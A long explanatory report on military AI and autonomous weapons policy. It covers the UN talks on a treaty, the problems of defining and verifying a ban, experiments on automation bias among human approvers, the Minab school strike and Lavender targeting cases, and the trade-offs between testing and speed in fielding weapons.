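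The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September. A few days later, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that the text fell well short of its hopes because a few delegations had demanded large changes at the last minute and important paragraphs were gone. Russia welcomed the text but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It supported human control provided each state could decide what form it took, but a standard that every government interprets for itself would change very little, even if its wording were strict.

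The treaty's review conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November, considered a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to negotiate binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

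The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. That majority is enough to pass a resolution in the General Assembly, but a single state can block a decision in the CCW.

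Supporters could negotiate the treaty in another forum, as happened with the 1997 landmine ban. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because of Russian threats. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still stigmatize the weapons, but at first it would mostly bind countries with no plans to build them.

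Even a strong treaty from Geneva would probably leave out the software that worries Amoroso and his co-authors most. The talks there cover systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes a headquarters program that ranks trucks for a commander. The three scholars want a separate treaty on military AI that covers such programs, with national military manuals as a fallback if diplomacy fails.

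### Why a ban is hard to define and verify

A treaty also has to identify the weapons it covers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of the broad US definition say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. One influential narrow definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human help, which excludes most of the weapons now in use or close to it.

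Simmons-Edler and colleagues would base oversight on how a system behaves. A system would get extra oversight if it depended on machine learning that brings particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and if that machine learning contributed to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human approver. This rule would include target-ranking software, which most definitions don't cover, but not an older weapon such as the Harpy, which behaves fairly predictably. The rule makes sense as a trigger for closer testing, but it would be far too broad as a ban because it would forbid a good deal of ordinary intelligence work.

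The ICRC's proposal avoids part of this problem because it depends on what triggers the weapon, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. It would prohibit a gun that fires at anything warm and human-shaped, even if the gun used no machine learning. Some cases would still be disputed. A munition programmed to attack motorcycles nominally targets objects, but its users would know that there was a person on each one.

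Verification is even harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may be a software setting, and some loitering munitions can already switch between waiting for approval and attacking by themselves. Examining the wreckage may not reveal which setting the operator used. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. Hehir reports that when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, even the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Logs like those in the Senate committee's draft would help, but the state under suspicion would hold them.

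A ban can do some good without inspectors. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have not made such lasers a normal weapon. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban. A munition that keeps searching for targets after the enemy jams its radio is worth much more to them, so if it were banned, they would have a stronger reason to cheat and to suspect others of cheating.

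## Does a human approver catch the machine's mistakes?

Inspectors may never be able to tell whether a weapon waited for approval, but researchers can measure how much that approval helps. If the software labels a milk tanker as a rocket launcher, the driver's life depends on whether the approver notices. Approval helps more when approvers catch more of these mistakes and reject fewer real launchers.

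### Why a catch rate is not enough

In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the mistakes lets 10 through and one who catches 20 percent lets 40 through, yet both satisfy a rule that a person must approve every strike.

Reviewers also reject some of the 950 valid targets. These rejections can also do harm, because a launcher that nobody strikes can still fire. The table adds invented rates for them.

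| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets rejected | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Careful: catches 80% of mistakes, rejects 10% of valid targets | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| Hasty: catches 20% of mistakes, rejects 2% of valid targets | 40 | 19 | 4.1% |
| Random: rejects every fifth nomination unseen | 40 | 190 | 5.0% |

The random reviewer catches as many mistakes as the hasty one, but does so by rejecting a fifth of all proposed strikes. The strikes that go ahead are as likely to be wrong as they would be with no reviewer. So a catch rate means little unless we also know how many valid targets the reviewer rejects.

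Replacing the hasty reviewer with the careful one prevents 30 wrong strikes but gives up 76 valid targets. That loss is small if the targets are parked trucks that a drone can look at again tomorrow, but it may be too great if they are launchers about to fire on a town.

A reviewer can also have a high average catch rate and still miss every mistake of one kind. Suppose 40 of the 50 mistakes are mislabelled vehicles and the other 10 are buildings with out-of-date database entries. A reviewer who studies every picture but never questions the database might catch all 40 vehicle mistakes and none of the building mistakes, which is still a catch rate of 80 percent.

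### Identifying aircraft against the clock

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject that involves a military task. (This is the same Michael Horowitz whose Pentagon office updated Directive 3000.09.) Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants checked an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures with part or all of a feature hidden.

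In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, and could then keep their answer or switch. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants switched 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. But the differences are modest, and the estimate for people with the most background is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both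 of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

A switch could also be right, because half the advice was good. Among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew little about AI were right in about half of the switches that changed the result, while those who knew a lot were right in nearly 70 percent. So knowledge of AI seems to have helped people choose which advice to take, which matters more for an approver than how much they take.

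The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would average 2.5. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been reasonable. Even without automation bias, an approver who can't tell a launcher from a tanker is a poor safeguard.

### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 future commanders of soldiers, all cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets volunteered in May 2025 for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

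In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the cadets' figure is based on only 20 wrong switches.

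Cadets probably caught fewer than 92 percent of the machine's errors. The counts suggest that the study included rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice. The cadet didn't switch answers in those rounds, so the study didn't record a failure. In a command post, an officer who made the same mistake as the software would approve the missile launch.

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45 percent of rounds for both groups, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. But their count apparently includes nearly every easy round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet was right from the start, received advice that agreed, and sensibly kept the answer. Each cadet played five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44 percent of all rounds, so there were roughly 520 easy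 rounds with advice. The paper counts 516 cases of aversion. The researchers call the measure narrow and say that it can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

People sometimes reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, by contrast, the automated identification was at fault.

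The reason the cadets did better is less certain. They scored 77 percent during practice, against 52 percent for the civilians, and knew more about AI, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped but say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

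The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to the survey's description of testing. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when it had not. This did not help them in the experiment, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, though it would be a good habit if the description were true. An officer who relies on a vendor's claim about testing could make the same mistake.

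### Following an assistant that is wrong

People looked much more gullible in experiments at the Wharton business school. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

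Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants didn't have to open the chatbot or follow its suggestions.

In the first of three studies, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who worked alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Participants who consulted it and received a wrong answer adopted it 79.8 percent of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall, although about half its answers were wrong.

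The 79.8 percent figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people. Participants working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's errors were the mistakes people tend to make anyway. Some of those who followed it would have given the same wrong answer without it. A better measure of the harm is the fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent when the chatbot was wrong, or about 14 fewer in every hundred.

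#### What a time limit changed

In the second study, 485 people did the puzzles, some with a 30-second limit on each and some with no limit. The limit clearly made people worse at the puzzles. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6 percent of those with the limit were right, compared with 46.9 percent of those without it. But the limit didn't make people follow wrong advice more often. Those who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it.

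Gupta (2026) drew a stronger lesson in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, writing that the time limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI rather than overriding it. The number comes from a combined analysis of all three studies, which compared people who adopted the chatbot's wrong answer with people who rejected it and found the right one. Under time pressure, only 6.2 percent rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, while more people rejected it and then gave a different wrong answer. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no increase in the odds to a nearly tenfold increase.

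This distinction matters for targeting because solving a puzzle requires finding the right answer, whereas an approver who suspects that a "launcher" is something else can stop the strike without knowing what the vehicle is. If it is a milk tanker, an approver who rejects the label but mistakes it for a fire engine still saves the driver. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a deadline makes people approve the machine's mistakes, though it is better evidence that people reason badly under a deadline. Approvers still need to reason well to avoid rejecting real launchers too.

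#### What helped

The third study, with 450 people, had more encouraging results. Half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, while the other half overrode 20.0 percent. They also took good advice slightly more often (92.2 percent versus 87.6 percent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of all advice.

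If approvers behaved like this, the feedback group would stop 21 of the 50 wrong nominations in the invented example and the others would stop 10. Even with feedback, 29 wrong strikes would still go ahead. Feedback is also hard to provide in war, because an officer may not learn who was in the vehicle until months later, or may never learn. Armies could provide it in training, though, by showing officers hundreds of past cases and telling them the known outcome after each decision.

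### Can civilians stand in for trained operators?

In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were suitable subjects because they saw no reason to think that the people who would do this identification task in real life would differ from the general public. Their later experiment with Samotin found a difference of about two to one, so it is risky to apply a rate measured in civilians to officers. The cadets are better evidence, but they are students whose targets were pictures, and nobody ranked them by how many they approved.

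Resisting bad advice was probably also easier in the aircraft test than it would be in a command post, because people committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer usually sees the box and the label first, and Amoroso and his co-authors warned that later judgments tend to stay close to the first suggestion. This may partly explain why the Wharton participants, who could consult the chatbot before answering, followed it so readily, though the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

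The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. Armed forces would presumably only want to use a system that was right far more often, and an officer might accept a hundred good nominations before a bad one appeared. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. So as software improves, it would make fewer wrong nominations, but the person checking them may get worse at catching those that remain.

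Unlike the participants, however, real approvers can ask for another drone pass, telephone an analyst, or wait. They also know that people may die, which is a stronger motive than the participants' 20 cents. The experiments are therefore more useful for finding out what improves people's judgment than for predicting how many bad strikes an officer will stop.

### The campaign against Iran

The war in Iran was a much larger trial, but almost no measurements from it have been published. According to Vision of Humanity, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, says its forces hit 1,000 targets on the opening day, 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of over 300 a day.

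US forces in the Iran war relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software, which combines data from many sources, recognises objects in images and helps staff find and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the operation, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said some processes now took seconds instead of hours or days. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes his assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If so, every strike had a human approver. But the assurance doesn't show how many proposed targets the approvers rejected, or how many of the approved ones were wrong.

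Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in US military tests, which is the closest published figure to an error rate. This doesn't mean that 40 percent of the targets in Iran were mistakes. The software may have improved in the two years since, and recognising a truck in a picture is only one step towards nominating it as a target, after which analysts may compare it with other intelligence. But if the software's accuracy was still close to 60 percent, the people checking it had many errors to catch.

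Military opinion is divided mainly over how much the software should do. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets because it can search so much data. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether the software only supports the targeting cycle or controls it. That distinction blurs when an approver can't check what the software shows, because software meant only to support the decision then largely determines it.

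A vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, quoted by SpaceWar, asked how thoroughly people review each target on a long list before they authorise it. Witnesses also warned Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. These worries are reasonable, but without figures on rejections and mistakes, neither the critics nor Admiral Cooper can show how well the reviews worked.

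### What happened at the school in Minab

The best-documented failure of the campaign happened on its first day, when a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. President Trump initially blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a continuing military investigation had found the United States responsible, citing US officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings. American forces were attacking an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base next to the school. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

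The school building had once been part of the base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between them, the watchtowers came down and the building got three public entrances. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Anyone who looked at commercial satellite images in February 2026 could have seen that the building was civilian, and the school had been online for years.

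Reported death tolls range from at least 157 to 182. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the lowest figure, which includes 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* puts the toll at 165. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, counted 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.

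#### Did anyone check?

A source told The Intercept (2026) that the normal procedure is to corroborate a target with other intelligence, then examine the target and the risk to nearby civilians as close to real time as possible. Just Security says the officers reportedly didn't check the agency's data against current images or intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the US military clearly had not taken all feasible precautions.

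Global Security Review reports instead that people validated the strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews, and that the likely cause was flawed intelligence, not AI. The two accounts can't both be complete, and each implies a different remedy. If nobody looked at a recent picture, a rule requiring someone to do so might have saved the school. If people looked and still approved the strike, they needed more than the picture, perhaps a warning that the database entry was years out of date.

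The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that people ignored the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. This remains an allegation. If it is true, automation bias is the wrong diagnosis, since the software displayed a correct warning and people disregarded it because they were in a hurry.

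An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but by 17 July the Pentagon had issued no official statement on the strike, according to Opinio Juris.

#### Was AI responsible?

It is unclear whether Maven nominated the school. Gupta recounts a Washington Post report that the school was on a US target list and that forces used Maven to suggest and rank targets and supply their coordinates. But a former senior defence official warned the newspaper not to assume that Maven had picked this target, because the site had probably been on American lists for years. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear but also says that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list, which no other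 account discussed here confirms.

Minab therefore can't show how often people miss an AI system's mistakes. But unless Admiral Cooper was wrong about his own command, it does show that a person's final approval didn't stop a missile from hitting a school, whoever or whatever nominated the target. If several officers reviewed the target and all relied on the same database entry, they added very little protection. Two reviewers who each catch 20 percent of mistakes would together catch 36 percent if their errors were unrelated, but they would catch none of the mistakes in a record they both trusted.

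### Lavender in Gaza

The dispute over Israel's Lavender software is about targeting people rather than buildings. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that a sample check had found the software wrong about 10 percent of the time and that the army went ahead anyway. The same officers described 20-second checks in this process to confirm that a target was male.

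If that account is right, approval was a formality. Checking a person's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or shopkeeper. The approver would therefore catch almost none of the most likely errors.

The army rejected the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute the outcomes to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement.

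That explanation would shift responsibility from the reviewer to commanders, but it wouldn't necessarily mean the strikes were more careful. If commanders decide that a 10 percent error rate is acceptable, a reviewer who approves a doubtful target may be following policy. Better training against automation bias would then change little, because the reviewer hasn't misunderstood the software. Kahn and colleagues similarly say of their own results that procedures instructing soldiers to trust an algorithm more than is warranted could do harm even if no individual were biased.

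### When approval is likely to work

The safeguard with the best evidence is giving approvers information independent of the AI. In the aircraft test's easier rounds, participants could check the advice against features visible in the picture, and most cadets who received wrong advice didn't switch to it. At Minab, recent satellite images contained independent information, but it apparently either never reached the people deciding or didn't change their decision. An approver who sees only the software's label may sometimes be suspicious but can't check whether the suspicion is right. The Cove suggests that legal officers ask whether a target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which is therefore a better safeguard than a second signature.

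Armies could also show an officer the picture before the label, as the aircraft test did. This would take a few more seconds but would stop the label from shaping the officer's first impression. It wouldn't suit defence against an incoming missile, and none of these experiments compared the two orders directly, but it would be easy to try.

Time matters mainly because it lets people use other information. In the Wharton results, participants with no time limit followed bad advice as often as those with one, which suggests that extra time alone won't make people reject it. An officer who stares at the same box for a minute instead of 20 seconds may just become surer of it. A minute spent getting a fresh image of the barn is much more useful. Commanders who want a high catch rate therefore have to allow enough time for the slowest check they expect someone to make, at least when the target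 can wait.

Training probably helps too, but there is little evidence for any particular kind. The cadets' results fit the idea that military education makes people less likely to follow bad advice, and the Wharton feedback group shows that people can improve quickly when they learn about their errors. There is less evidence for lectures on automation bias than for practice on realistic cases where the machine is sometimes wrong and trainees see the answers afterwards. Officers also need to be able to recognise the object themselves, which the civilians in the aircraft test mostly couldn't do.

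Of the conditions, the freedom to refuse has the least experimental support, because the participants faced no penalty for refusing. But it very likely matters. If the claims about Gaza are true, officers felt judged by the number of targets they produced, and if CNN's sources are right, people at Central Command put speed ahead of a warning. In both cases, someone with doubts would have had a reason to keep quiet. A commander who wants real checks has to accept that some launchers will be wrongly rejected, and not punish the people who rejected them.

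### The data that would settle it

Armed forces could measure most of this by planting known errors among the nominations in an exercise and counting how many the approvers stop. The errors might include a tanker labeled as a launcher or a school with an old database entry. Airport security services test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones are in operations, since people who expect half the labels to be wrong will be unusually alert.

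Such an exercise would also show how many valid targets approvers reject. Records from a war rarely show this, because the army may never find out what a rejected vehicle was, but the testers in an exercise already know. They could vary the time allowed, hide or show the software's confidence score, and tell some officers that their commander was counting approvals. With enough trials, they could report separately how often officers catch mislabelled vehicles, old data and civilians who arrive late.

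An army would still need records from real operations, because people don't behave in an exercise exactly as they do in a war. For each nomination, the log should record what the software recommended, what other information the approver opened, how long the decision took and what later evidence showed. The logs and incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would supply some of this. But a repository of near misses wouldn't show how many mistakes approvers failed to catch. Forty caught mistakes could be 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 400, and an army would have to search for the mistakes that got through to find out.

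## Do testing and review make systems safer, and how much time do they cost?

Testing and review are supposed to remove most of a system's mistakes before it is used, so that the person approving its actions has fewer to catch. They can delay a weapon before it first reaches the troops and again for each important new version. That delay is separate from the time a human check takes in battle. A ship's missile defences may take years to approve and then fire without human approval, while headquarters software that arrived last month may need a lawyer's approval for every target it ranks.

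### What testers look for in a targeting system

Testers of the software that labelled the truck beside the barn might start with pictures whose contents they already know. They would count the launchers it misses and the other vehicles it labels as launchers. A high average score can hide poor results in some conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 test pictures show open ground in daylight, where the software is right 99 percent of the time. The other 100 show farm buildings at dusk, where it is right 69 percent of the time. Its average is 96 percent, which would mislead a unit that fights among farms at dusk.

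The testers would also check whether the confidence scores match how often the software is right. If it gives 200 vehicles a score of 87 percent, about 174 of them should be launchers. If only 120 are, an analyst who trusts the score will approve many wrong targets.

Next, they need to test the version of the model that will fly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that the best object-detection models on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A good result from a data centre therefore isn't enough to clear a munition for use.

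Testers should also try to fool the software. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that mask body heat. A test without such tricks measures only how the system performs when no one is trying to deceive it.

Finally, soldiers have to use the whole system in field trials. For the loitering munition, testers would jam the radio link, check whether the attack run ends after forty minutes, and time how long an ordinary operator takes to call off the attack. These trials can reveal faults that have nothing to do with image recognition, such as an abort button that tired operators can't find.

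Rare faults are the hardest to find. If the munition targets the wrong object on one flight in 100, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 test flights will not reveal the fault. Testers would need about 300 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights, they would need about 3,000, which would take 300 days at ten flights a day. Simulation is much faster, but it only reveals faults that the simulator can reproduce.

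A cautious official can always find a reason for one more test, so somebody has to decide how rare a fault must be before the weapon is good enough. Directive 3000.09 leaves that threshold open with its phrase "acceptable levels".

### Why a model that keeps changing needs testing again

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly, have made the "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete. By contrast, a tester can usually assume that next year's artillery shells will behave like this year's.

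A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because its surroundings change. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) calls this drift. For example, the software over the farmland may have learned from summer pictures. If it snows, or the enemy starts hiding launchers under netting that looks like hay, the earlier test results no longer describe how well the software works. Engineers would discover this only through continued monitoring, and would then have to retrain the model and test it again.

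Retraining can introduce new faults. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars that engineers trained on crash data. The cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more. Similarly, a team that adds pictures of milk tankers to its training data might fix one mistake but make the software miss launchers that resemble tankers. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests as well as check the fix.

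Models that write text are harder still to test, because they can give different answers to the same question and people use them for so many things. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Today's models may do better, but the wide range suggests that an army can't assume a new model will be as reliable as the one it replaces.

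The delay depends on how much of the test the army has to repeat. Suppose a full trial of the munition takes four months. After an update, testers could run the new version on every stored picture in two days and repeat the twenty riskiest flights in a week. That would fit even within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models, but it would miss any fault that appeared only in the skipped flights. An army would have to build the picture library and the test range in advance, and pay people to maintain them.

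### What accidents can and can't prove

Supporters of guardrails often argue from accidents. Scharre compares Stuxnet, which had built-in safeguards, with NotPetya, which had none. The comparison illustrates well what a technical limit can do, but it doesn't show that testing or official review works, because CNAS doesn't describe what tests either weapon went through. It also can't show how much safeguards usually help. That would require counting less memorable cases, which may well exist, of malware that had safeguards but still did damage and malware that had none but did no damage.

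The US Navy's accident is harder to interpret. Hehir writes that during a recent test at sea, a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and that the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. She uses the accident to argue that people struggle to correct fast systems in time, but she doesn't explain why the drone escaped control, and its AI may not have been involved. If the radio link failed, the Navy needs a better link or a drone that stops when it loses the link. If an operator sent the wrong command, the Navy needs better controls or training.

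The accident also partly supports testing, because it happened during a test. A drone that is out of control for three minutes among warships in a crowded strait could do much more harm. But the test made the drone safer only if engineers found and fixed the cause, and Hehir doesn't report whether they did.

Older weapons provide better evidence that skipping tests can be dangerous. Steckler recalls that US forces rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where marines had to rely on it even though it was highly prone to failure. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more of the planes than enemy fire did. More recently, the Switchblade, an American loitering munition, performed poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing hadn't prepared it for the sophisticated jamming there. Realistic trials are good at finding faults like these.

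Still, years of testing don't guarantee a safe machine. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and cleared it for operations in 2019. The next year, a series of accidents grounded the fleet for months. Some weapons fielded quickly have also reached combat without an obvious disaster. SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

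Delays in supplying equipment can also kill people. According to Steckler, hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years in supplying mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan. He doesn't blame testing for those delays, so his example doesn't show that testing causes such deaths.

None of these cases shows how common serious hidden faults are or how many of them a test would catch. The cases make it very likely that testing sometimes prevents deaths, but they don't show that every test prevents more deaths than the resulting delay causes.

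### What keeps new systems from reaching the troops

A review delays a weapon only if the weapon would be ready sooner without it. Suppose the senior review takes five months and the factory needs fourteen months to build the first batch of munitions. If the two run at the same time, abolishing the review saves no time. If the factory can't start until the review is complete, abolishing it saves the full five months. The length of a step alone therefore doesn't determine how much time removing it would save.

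Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry, universities and the Ukrainian armed forces. From their accounts, he identified eight barriers to the military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as his main case.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Is it a guardrail? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the sensors and computers that good autonomy needs | No |
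| Culture | The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone, the Shadow | No |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one loitering munition | Mostly not |
| Politics | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | No |
| Industry | American drone makers struggle to replace Chinese parts | Partly, since US rules limit Chinese parts in weapons |
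| Testing | The Fire Scout needed six years of development and assessment after its first flight | Yes |
| Integration | Operators of larger Army drones train for at least a year | Mostly not |
| Oversight | Pilots wait for permission to strike | Yes |

The last column is an interpretation, and some entries are debatable. The rule on Chinese parts counts as a guardrail because it limits how companies may build a weapon, but many people who want fewer limits on military AI would presumably keep it. One manufacturer told CNN that the rule made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive."

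Most of Steckler's barriers would remain if the Pentagon abolished every test and review. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of autonomous drones within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on the programme blamed bureaucracy. Replicator had no budget line, so it drew on money from the armed services and had to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Weak manufacturing was another cause. Replicator was slow even though most of its drones were Switchblades, which had been poorly tested.

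But Steckler doesn't measure how many months each barrier adds, and his interviews aren't enough to rank them. He cites a RAND report that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Those shares don't show how long testing delays a system, because engineers can often test one part while they build another.

#### Testing as a cause of delay

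Problems with testing are one reason the Pentagon has not met its goal of developing weapons rapidly, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news article on a report by the GAO. This supports the opponents' complaint about delay, but the GAO recommended changing how the Pentagon tests. Its auditors compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies, which get complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated rounds. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) made 13 recommendations and concluded that adopting more of those practices could help the Pentagon buy weapons faster.

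One of those practices is to involve testers early. If a tester finds in the second month that the munition can't tell launchers from tankers at dusk, engineers can collect better pictures while others work on the airframe. If testers first find the fault in a final trial two years later, everyone has to wait for the repair. The munition had the fault all along, though it is easy to blame the test for the delay.

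Unclear rules can also waste time. Lugo and Davis traced two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for ordinary software, through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, its main route for buying software. They checked whether the rules explained what to do for each document and decision. The pathway provided a workable basis for frequent releases and for testing AI, but it gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing model versions, deciding when to retrain a model, or handling drift.

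Some of the missing instructions are in other documents. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a programme's staff may need, three of which apply only to a single service. Offices therefore have to interpret the rules themselves, and do so inconsistently. Two offices buying the same target-finding software might ask for different evidence, and the supplier might have to produce both sets. Lugo and Davis recommend putting AI-specific instructions into the documents that programmes already have to write, which might save time without removing any check. But their programmes were imaginary and they didn't measure any delay, so the time saving is only a sensible prediction.

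#### People who have worked on the problem

Scharre claims that bureaucracy and slow purchasing hold AI back more than policy does. Most of Steckler's examples fit this claim, but it is an expert's judgment, and Scharre offers no measurements to support it.

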